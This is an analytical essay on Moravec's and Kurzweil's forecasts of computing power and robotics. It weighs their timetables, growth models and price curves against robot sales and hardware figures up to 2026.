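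In the journal's commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen drew the bolder conclusion from Deep Blue that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for problems other than chess. Moravec replied that general-purpose processors tend to catch up with specialised ones. He acknowledged that graphics chips were a strong exception but thought their advantage might not last. It has lasted, and without it computers would have reached his $1,000 milestone much later.

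### Why AI had marked time

Many AI researchers thought intelligent machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched an insect. Moravec answered that AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990, while computing power in general grew 100,000-fold.

He blamed falling budgets. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he recounted that AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, when American defence agencies were spending freely after Sputnik, then $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Each was about as fast as the one before. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer also ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Their machines then doubled in speed every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same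 years programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Computer chess had improved steadily all along, and it was the only prominent field whose researchers could borrow supercomputers, because manufacturers wanted the publicity.

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, argued that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the field should give supercomputers to a few people and fire everyone else. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that. Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each one's computing a hundred times more powerful, a gain worth about seven years, but that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the favoured 1% would still have been better off.

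Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers cost $100,000 a year each, and so do their workstations. The workstations start at 100 MIPS and the price of computing halves every year, so human-level AI, which needs 100 million MIPS, arrives in year 20. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without an estimate of how many trials AI needs and how quickly people and machines can carry them out. If large teams were no less efficient than small ones, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap.

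Hanson had found a gap in Moravec's forecast. Moravec conceded that AI requires trial and error by many people as well as fast machines, so the year when computers match the brain's processing power is not enough to date AI's arrival. The forecast also needs an estimate of the number of trials, and Moravec gave only an upper limit of about 10¹⁸, the number of survival experiments he thought evolution had needed to produce intelligence.

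Hanson also noted that many researchers had avoided the fields in Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, because these obviously needed faster computers. They worked instead on problems that seemed to need more knowledge, where faster machines might not help. The Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch added that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s, had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but had achieved little. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most of the field believed. He argued that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, and AI's computers had been about a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that AI needed better hardware, but it doesn't show that better hardware would be enough.

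### Moravec's paradox

Computers of the 1950s could do as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, but when researchers connected them to cameras and mechanical arms, the machines took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. Calculation and formal reasoning, which people find hard, turned out to be much easier for machines than seeing and moving, which people do without effort. Moravec had written about this contrast in *Mind Children*, and others later named it Moravec's paradox.

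Moravec attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have depended on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain circuits for both. Arithmetic is recent, and the brain has no such circuits for it. When people do arithmetic, billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement process only about one digit a second, so a machine with very little computing power can do it faster. Early computers seemed powerful only because people compared them with humans at a task humans do badly.

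In the 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. The peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover within a half century. He was right that machines would master chess long before housework. But he ranked social interaction among the hardest abilities, and machines now hold fluent conversations while robots still struggle with laundry.

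### The timetable

The first date in the book was "maybe around 2005", when Moravec expected household robots that could keep a home clean, according to a passage quoted in *Books : reviews* (2005), a reader's notes hosted by the University of York. Four generations of "universal robots", as big as people and suited to many jobs, would follow about a decade apart. The table uses the computing figures from his 2000 article.

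| Expected | Comparable animal | Operations per second | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | 5 × 10⁹ | Does almost any simple chore, but only as programmed |
| 2020 | Mouse | 10¹¹ | Adapts, repeating what worked and avoiding what didn't |
| 2030 | Monkey | 5 × 10¹² | Rehearses tasks in simulation and learns by imitation |
| 2040 | Human | 10¹⁴ | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

Moravec based the spacing of his timetable on evolution. He compared the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the number of bits of memory in large computers, and found that computers grew about as much in ten years as nervous systems had in a hundred million. At that rate, the 400 million years of vertebrate mental evolution correspond to 40 years of computer development. The comparison is loose, and he admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. By the same measure,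 ordinary computers would reach the human level, 100 billion bits, by about 2005, when he expected robots to be somewhere between a fish and a lizard.

The timetable also puts humanlike robots 10 to 20 years after humanlike hardware. Moravec had noticed that commercial robots tended to use techniques about a decade after laboratories first showed them, because customers demanded reliability. They rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. After six months without a mistake, he wrote, customers would forgive one. He was less cautious in the 1998 commentary, where he spoke of working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

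### Vacuum cleaners, warehouse trucks and cars

Household cleaning robots went on sale earlier than Moravec had forecast. iRobot, co-founded by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, began selling the Roomba robot vacuum in 2002 and sold a million within about two years. In March 2005 the York reviewer still saw no mass-market home cleaner "in sight". The reviewer was wrong about the market, but the claim was fair if it meant the machine Moravec described in 2000, which would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. The first Roombas bounced off the furniture and made no map. iRobot released its first model that mapped rooms with a camera in 2015 and its first self-emptying model in 2018.

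Moravec imagined a hundred million potential customers, and the market has grown to that scale. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks counted 55 million cleaning robots from one of his companies. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reported that machines for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning were by far the largest group in 2024.

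For industry, Moravec planned a basketball-sized "navigation head" with cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer, which would turn existing vehicles into robots. After a worker led the vehicle along a route once, it would drive the route by itself. He co-founded Seegrid in 2003 to develop the idea, and the company went on to sell self-driving pallet trucks and tow tractors. He had hoped to convert perhaps a million forklifts, but Seegrid has fallen far short of that number.

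Other companies built the larger market. In 2000 Moravec counted about ten thousand mobile robots at work worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025 alone. But many warehouse robots don't perceive their surroundings the way he intended. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, for example, navigate by reading coded stickers on the floor, in areas closed to people. Moravec had classed robots that depend on such markers with insects.

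Driverless cars took longer. Moravec wrote that experimental vehicles in the 1990s had driven across entire countries, mostly unaided, on computers of about 100 MIPS. According to Brooks, Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. When a car's software can't interpret a dead traffic light, remote staff can instruct it to ignore the light, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In May 2026, Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

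### Humanoids

No universal robot was on sale for ordinary chores in 2010. The closest was probably the PR2, a research robot with two arms and wheels that the laboratory Willow Garage sold for $400,000. Researchers at Berkeley programmed one to fold towels, which took it about 25 minutes each. The PR2's onboard computers were well beyond the 5,000 MIPS that Moravec had assigned to a lizard, so something other than processing power delayed the first generation.

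Companies now build humanoid robots in quantity, though estimates of the number vary. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales of full-size humanoids (over 140 centimetres tall) at about 7,000. Its secretary general said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect training data. Carmakers were trying out a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

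Sales rose steeply in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone in the first half, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Even the higher figure is weak evidence that the robots are useful. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, according to the industry tracker HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and the federation notes that humanoids often need a human to control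 them remotely.

Robots have lagged well behind their processors. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a $3,499 computer for robots released in 2025, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in very low-precision arithmetic, 20 times Moravec's figure for a human. But it has only 128 gigabytes of memory, about a thousandth of the 100 terabytes he assigned to the brain and roughly what a mouse would have under his rule of one byte per operation per second. Moravec could fairly argue that, judged by memory, the hardware is only at the level he expected for 2020.

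The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec predicted. Robots already learn tasks by imitation, which he expected around 2030, but none can do the wide range of simple chores he expected in 2010. He did foresee in the 1998 paper how robots would learn. He wrote that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, would process the training data and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot.

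### Brooks and the makers

Brooks thinks the current humanoid robots will never learn to use their hands well. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025), he describes an experiment by Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist who studies touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that detect light pressure, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

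Figure and Tesla, two American humanoid makers, plan to teach their robots largely from video of people at work. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch and force. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit the right signals. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. He expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks thinks investors backing general-purpose humanoid assistants are wasting their money. Brooks has a stake in the matter, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

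Figure replies that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video without costly demonstrations. A reader of Brooks's essay offered a better argument for the makers. Language models mastered language from text alone, which sceptics had said no machine could do without experience of the things that words refer to, so perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch. But the reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and nobody has anything like that much data on hands at work.

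AgiBot, the Chinese company that led the market in the first half of 2026, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company argued that such numbers prove it can manufacture robots steadily and deploy them effectively. The numbers are good evidence about manufacturing, but they don't measure what the robots can do once delivered, which is what Brooks doubts.

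Safety is another obstacle. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid in case it falls. Someone apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied on his site that factories already accept robots that work in separate enclosures, and that two years was a conservative estimate for one that can safely leave its enclosure. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

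Brooks also doubts that robot bodies will get cheaper as computers did. Chips became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking the parts, but a robot that lifts a box needs motors and limbs strong enough to lift it. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he estimated that today's robots may be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four, compared with the millionfold improvement that Moravec's forecast relied on for the robot's "brain".

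## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec mostly treated the falling price of computing as a past trend that would probably continue. Kurzweil tried to explain it. He argued that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, that technology is such a process, and that computing is one case of it. If he is right, forecasters have a better reason to extend the curve than its past record. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil uses the law to argue that the singularity is inevitable, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from it.

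### What the law states

Kurzweil's 2001 essay starts from the idea that an evolutionary process speeds up through positive feedback, because it uses the products of each stage to make the next. DNA gave living things a way to record designs that worked and build on them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design new ones. Kurzweil argued that this feedback makes the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.

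As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Kurzweil thought this would make the growth rate itself grow exponentially, producing a double exponential in which doubling times keep shrinking.

Any method of improving a technology, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. A new paradigm then takes over with its own S-curve, and Kurzweil expects the successive curves to add up to continuing exponential growth.

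Kurzweil applied the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and so expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every decade would give about 15,000 years, but he also expected the doubling time to shorten.

### Moore's law as the fifth paradigm

Kurzweil's first paradigm in computing was the electromechanical calculator, as used in the 1890 US census. The next three were the relay machines of wartime British codebreakers; vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election; and computers with individual transistors, which guided early space launches. The integrated circuit was the fifth, so Kurzweil regarded Moore's law as one S-curve among several and did not base his forecast on it.

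This protects him from a common criticism, which Tuomi made in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, that people had stretched an observation about chip manufacturing to cover the economics of computing and even social development. Kurzweil's claim has its own, longer record, but he needs a reason to expect a sixth paradigm.

Kurzweil (2004) wrote in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that investors start looking for a replacement as a method matures, so the next one is usually already in use somewhere by the time the old one reaches its limit. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until, by about 1960, they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios.

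That is a plausible account of how new technologies arrive, but four replacements don't show that another must always come, or come in time. Computing drew Kurzweil's attention because new technologies had kept replacing old ones. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of choosing convenient examples and ignoring technologies that broke the law. A reply there said the complaint needs specifics. Passenger aircraft are a good example, since airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor.

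Kurzweil could answer that the law is clearest in information technologies, where he said it could be measured "with remarkable precision". But he also claimed that it applies to all technology. If aircraft are excluded, the law is a generalisation about computing and a few related fields, and his appeal to evolution in general supports it less.

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. In an essay he chose again for *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a collection marking fifteen years since *The Singularity Is Near*, he described it as massively parallel computing in three dimensions. Graphics processors have made computing massively parallel and account for much of the recent improvement. Manufacturers also stack memory chips in layers, but most processors still have a single layer of silicon transistors, and nanotubes have not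 replaced them. So far, the record supports Kurzweil's general belief that engineers would find a new approach more than it supports his specific prediction of what that approach would be.

### The model of computing power and knowledge

Kurzweil's essay includes a simplified mathematical model of the feedback. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

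V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, so

W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge that exists at the start. Kurzweil's integral has no W₀. Taken literally, it begins with no knowledge and therefore no computing power, and nothing ever grows. This is easy to repair. With some starting knowledge, V and W both grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time.

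To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil added N, the spending on computation, which he assumed grows exponentially for reasons outside the model. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing. If spending starts at 1 and grows as e^(nt), then

dW/dt = C₁C₂e^(nt)W

W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the exponent contains an exponential. The growth rate is C₁C₂e^(nt), so the doubling time halves each time spending doubles.

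Kurzweil gave a different solution, which in simplified notation is V = A(b^(ct))^(dt), and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his formula is the same as V = Ab^(cdt²), an exponential of t squared. It does not solve his equations, because its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, while the equations require the growth rate to rise by the same percentage. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, restated the model, gave its solution as exp(Ct²) and also called it a double exponential.

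The difference becomes large within a few decades. Suppose computing power doubles once a year at first and twice a year a decade later. After forty years, the printed formula gives five doublings a year and the correct solution gives 16. Over the whole period, the printed formula produces 120 doublings and the correct one 216.

The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, because he derived them from a separate formula instead of the model. That formula is a true double exponential that he fitted to historical machines.

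The correct solution implies far more acceleration than Kurzweil found. By his figures, price-performance doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year in the 1990s, so its growth rate tripled. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending should also have tripled. But spending on computation rose far more than that, as computing grew from almost nothing into one of the world's largest industries.

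### What happens if power is not proportional to knowledge

The model also depends heavily on V being proportional to W. Suppose that power grows as W^a instead, and leave out the growth in spending. Then

dW/dt = cW^a

If a is below 1, each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before, and growth is polynomial. With a = ½, for example, W eventually grows as t². If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Each case in the table starts with W = 1 and growth of 7% a year.

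| a | W after 100 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Grows as t² |
| 0.9 | 200 | Grows as t¹⁰ |
| 1 | 1,100 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 170,000 | Infinite after 143 years |
| 2 | (already infinite) | Infinite after 14 years |

After ten years, the cases from 0.9 to 1.1 are still within about 5% of one another, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a short run of data. A century later, they differ by a factor of more than 800.

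Kurzweil called the linear assumption conservative because innovations, such as better circuit designs and better processor layouts, tend to multiply computing power rather than add to it. Moravec tried out this idea in a model that Sandberg describes, in which computing power grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W). If computers produce the knowledge, it grows at the rate dW/dt = e^W and becomes infinite at a finite date. So the assumption Kurzweil considered more realistic does not give the exponential growth he was trying to explain.

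Moravec also considered a fixed number of people working without help from computers. Their knowledge grows by the same amount each year, so V = e^W grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Past exponential growth is weak evidence for the feedback in Kurzweil's law, since this model produces the same curve without that feedback.

In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said it was hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He suggested that knowledge, W, might grow at a rate proportional to W log W, by analogy with a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. Growth would then be double exponential and would not reach infinity at a finite date. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* likewise finds no theoretical basis for expecting doubling times to fall to zero. Yet Kurzweil's own chart of evolutionary milestones follows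 a hyperbola, according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, and a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil does not predict infinite growth. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but outsiders have trouble seeing further. Some critics miss this, including Bess in *Appendix L*. Bess takes Kurzweil's claim that the next two rounds of progress will take 14 years and seven years, keeps halving the interval, and finds that after fifteen rounds each takes about eight hours. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals don't halve each time. Equal amounts of progress take roughly 13 years, then seven, then four and a half, then three and a half. Bess's absurd result follows from hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil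 rejected.

The exponent a could also be below 1. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. If something similar is true of computing, exponentially growing spending can still hide the diminishing returns. With a = ½ and spending that grows as e^(nt), knowledge eventually grows exponentially at twice the rate of spending. The chart would look much as Kurzweil expects, but the exponential growth would last only as long as spending kept growing.

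Sandberg asks why N should grow independently of W, since better technology makes an economy richer and more able to pay for research. Adding that feedback to Kurzweil's equations can again produce an infinity. The model therefore gives exponential or double-exponential growth only under rather specific assumptions, and Kurzweil gave little evidence for preferring them.

### Is technology an evolutionary process?

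Kurzweil thinks of technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his view, both increase "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for living things, and making money for a program that evolves stock market strategies. Order isn't the same as complexity, because a simpler theory may fit its purpose better than a complicated one.

But Kurzweil offers no unit of order, so nobody can check the claim that it increases exponentially. Bacteria have survived for billions of years, and it isn't obvious that a person fits the purpose of survival better, let alone how many times better. Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across the history of life is the milestone chart. In *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2001), the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier questioned whether such trends predict anything or only connect an arbitrary selection of dots, and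 he did not think that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

Technology also differs from biological evolution because inventors choose their goals, borrow ideas from unrelated fields and can abandon a design before anyone builds it. Kurzweil can reply that these differences make technology advance faster, which is what he claims. But the model of V and W includes no mutation, selection or survival. It requires only that better computers help people make still better ones. Kurzweil's forecast for computing therefore depends on how strong this effect is, not on a theory of evolution or the history of life.

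### The S-curve objection

Kurzweil addresses the objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it did for rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He answers that evolutionary processes draw on resources that are "relatively unbounded", namely their own growing order and the variety of the environment around them. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, thinks technology's exponential growth will end too. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve.

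The standard S-curve is the logistic function. Growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount that remains:

X = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) took this as the point where people can tell the two apart.

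Modis then argued that computing could not grow much more. Kurzweil had said that many trends were approaching the "knee" where growth begins to look explosive. Modis thought that a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size. He concluded that if computing was already having serious effects, only about a tenfold increase remained.

This step is weak because nobody has seen a finished computer industry, whereas people can predict how tall a tree will grow from other trees they have seen. Computers had already changed banking, science and warfare by the 1970s, and their price-performance has since improved far more than tenfold.

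Some of Modis's forecasts have also failed. In 2012 he said the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow at most eightfold. The newest chip on his chart, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip released in 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He also expected Internet use to level off at 72% of Americans, but more than 90% are now online. He expected it to level off within ten years at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union, but well over half of them were online by 2022.

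Kurzweil generally replies that growth within one paradigm levels off in an S-curve, but the larger process continues through a series of paradigms. Modis answers that such a series also has a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, Italy built its railways in three waves, and each set of waves formed one large S-curve. He also expects a lull between waves, about as long as the period of rapid growth before it. He forecast a lull of about twenty years for microchips, but transistor counts have not shown one so far.

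Modis is surely right that growth has a final ceiling. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume of space that grows only as t³, so its resources could not grow exponentially forever. Kurzweil accepts that physical limits will matter, but only in a couple of centuries. He and Modis disagree about how high the ceiling is.

Fitting an S-curve to early data can't settle that, as Modis's own work on world population shows. A fit to recent data levels off at around 9 billion people. When he fitted the same kind of curve to population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in 2700, almost 200 times higher. He recognised that the second figure was very uncertain, but even his 75% error margin leaves it far above 9 billion.

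Modis has since relied more on the spacing of historical milestones. In 2012 he calculated that an exponential trend would put the next milestone in 2009 and an S-curve would put it in 2033. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis), noted that three milestones implied by the exponential had failed to appear. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than his own S-curve forecast. He places AI near the peak of change and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, with a smaller effect. Because he decides which events count as milestones, this is not a strong test of either curve.

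### What would count against the law

Kurzweil can explain almost any slowdown as a gap between paradigms, so no slowdown can refute his law unless he says how long a gap may last. A reasonable test can be based on his own data, in which doubling times shortened from one paradigm to the next during the 20th century. If the doubling time for price-performance lengthened and stayed long for a decade or two after a new paradigm took over, the double exponential would be wrong. If it only stopped shrinking, growth might still be exponential, but the machines would arrive later than Kurzweil predicted.

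If price-performance improved more slowly while research budgets grew quickly, better computers would not be helping enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the work. That would be direct evidence against the feedback at the centre of the law, and stronger evidence than a slowdown when investment was low.

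## Kurzweil's computing price curve against the machines since built

Kurzweil's main evidence that doubling times shrink is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. For each machine, he calculated how many operations per second $1,000 would buy in constant dollars. On the chart's logarithmic scale, the points curve upward instead of forming a straight line. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

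Kurzweil fitted a formula to these machines and extended it through the 21st century. It has turned out much too optimistic about the machines built in the 25 years since. On the most natural comparison, computing in 2026 costs a few hundred times more than he predicted.

### The fitted formula

In simplified notation, the formula is

operations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

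In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of an operation per second, or about one operation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion operations per second. The table also gives the doubling time the formula implies for each year.

| Year | Operations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
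| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |

The value for 2000 is about right. Home computers then ran at up to about a billion cycles a second and could complete more than one instruction per cycle.

The values from 2000 onward are harder to interpret because Kurzweil was by then counting neural-network calculations, which he estimated were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. But the formula has no jump in 2000, and it reaches his brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ in late 2023, the year he gave, without any extra allowance for the lower price. Multiplying its results by 100 would move that date to 2017. The most generous reading is that the formula already includes this allowance, so the 10¹⁷ operations it predicts for 2026 are neural-network operations, which would cost the same as 10¹⁵ ordinary ones.

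### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Kurzweil's $1,000 is worth about $1,900 in 2026 if his constant dollars are those of 2000. That is close to the list price of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that peaks at about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses these numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, as a common standard for comparing old and new hardware.

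AI programs can work with much less precision, and chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. For the chips that AI companies buy, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives an average of 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second per dollar at the end of 2025. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by eight gives the speed on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, $1,900 buys about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia advertises a higher speed for the RTX 5090, about 3 × 10¹⁵, but this is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros.

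| Operations counted | Speed for $1,000 in 2000 dollars | Shortfall against 10¹⁷ | Shortfall against 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, RTX 5090 | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 8-bit, average AI chip | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 300 times | 3 times |
| 4-bit, RTX 5090's advertised peak | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 30 times | None |

The last column applies the hundredfold allowance. This is fair for the 32-bit figure, because 32-bit arithmetic is the ordinary kind. For the other two rows it counts the same saving twice, because low-precision arithmetic is already the simpler neural-network calculation Kurzweil had in mind, although he expected analog circuits to do it. The fairest comparisons are therefore 32-bit operations against 10¹⁵ and 8-bit operations against 10¹⁷, which fall short by factors of 10 and 300. These factors differ so much because low precision has saved less than Kurzweil assumed.

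All these figures overstate how much computing a dollar buys. They use the chips' theoretical peak speeds and leave out the price of the rest of the computer. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside customer would pay.

By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2018, so the hardware is about eight years late. Hardware in 2000 was roughly on schedule.

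### Which machines went on the chart

Kurzweil described his 49 machines as famous and gave no rule for choosing them. Some are awkward to price. The British government built its wartime codebreaking machines in secret and never sold them. The UNIVAC that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election cost more than a million dollars and could not be bought in $1,000 units. The census tabulator is hard to compare with the others because it could only count cards, about one every two seconds, according to the economist William Nordhaus's history of computing costs, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and someone has to decide how many "calculations" that is.

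The type of machine also changes along the curve, from large institutional machines among the early electronic computers to personal computers at the end, which give far more speed for the money. Nordhaus found that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. The two-year difference explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Buyers who moved from shared mainframes to personal computers did gain, so Kurzweil could fairly count the improvement. But the switch could happen only once, and extending the curve assumes that gains of the same size will continue.

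Tuomi criticised the data behind Moore's law in a similar way. When Gordon Moore revised his forecast in 1975, his newest data point was a memory chip with 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculations, close to the 65,000 he had predicted ten years earlier. Moore had also changed what he was counting, from the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to the largest number on any chip. On a chart he published in 1979, most of Intel's chips were below the line by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Tuomi concluded that the law had never been valid and that its flexibility had allowed people to choose data that fit it.

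Kurzweil plotted speed per dollar rather than components, so Moore's arithmetic doesn't affect his chart directly. In a more relevant comment on Tuomi's paper, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that the data suggest a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months, a difference that matters a great deal for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's.

US government figures show computer prices falling by 23% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, which halves them about every three years. But those figures are for whole computers. Nordhaus gives the example of an $809 Dell computer of 2005 with a $218 processor, where most of the money went on disks, ports, software and assembly. He found that the cost of computing speed halved about every 1.4 years over almost the same period. Kling's figure is reasonable for someone buying a computer, but too slow for what Kurzweil was forecasting.

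### Independent measurements of the trend

Nordhaus used all 253 devices for which he could find a usable price and speed, and measured their speed relative to that of a person doing arithmetic by hand. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several, starting with addition times for the oldest machines, then formulas that included memory and multiplication (one of them Moravec's), and finally standard sets of real programs. The cost included both buying and running the machine. As a check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ on his linked tests.

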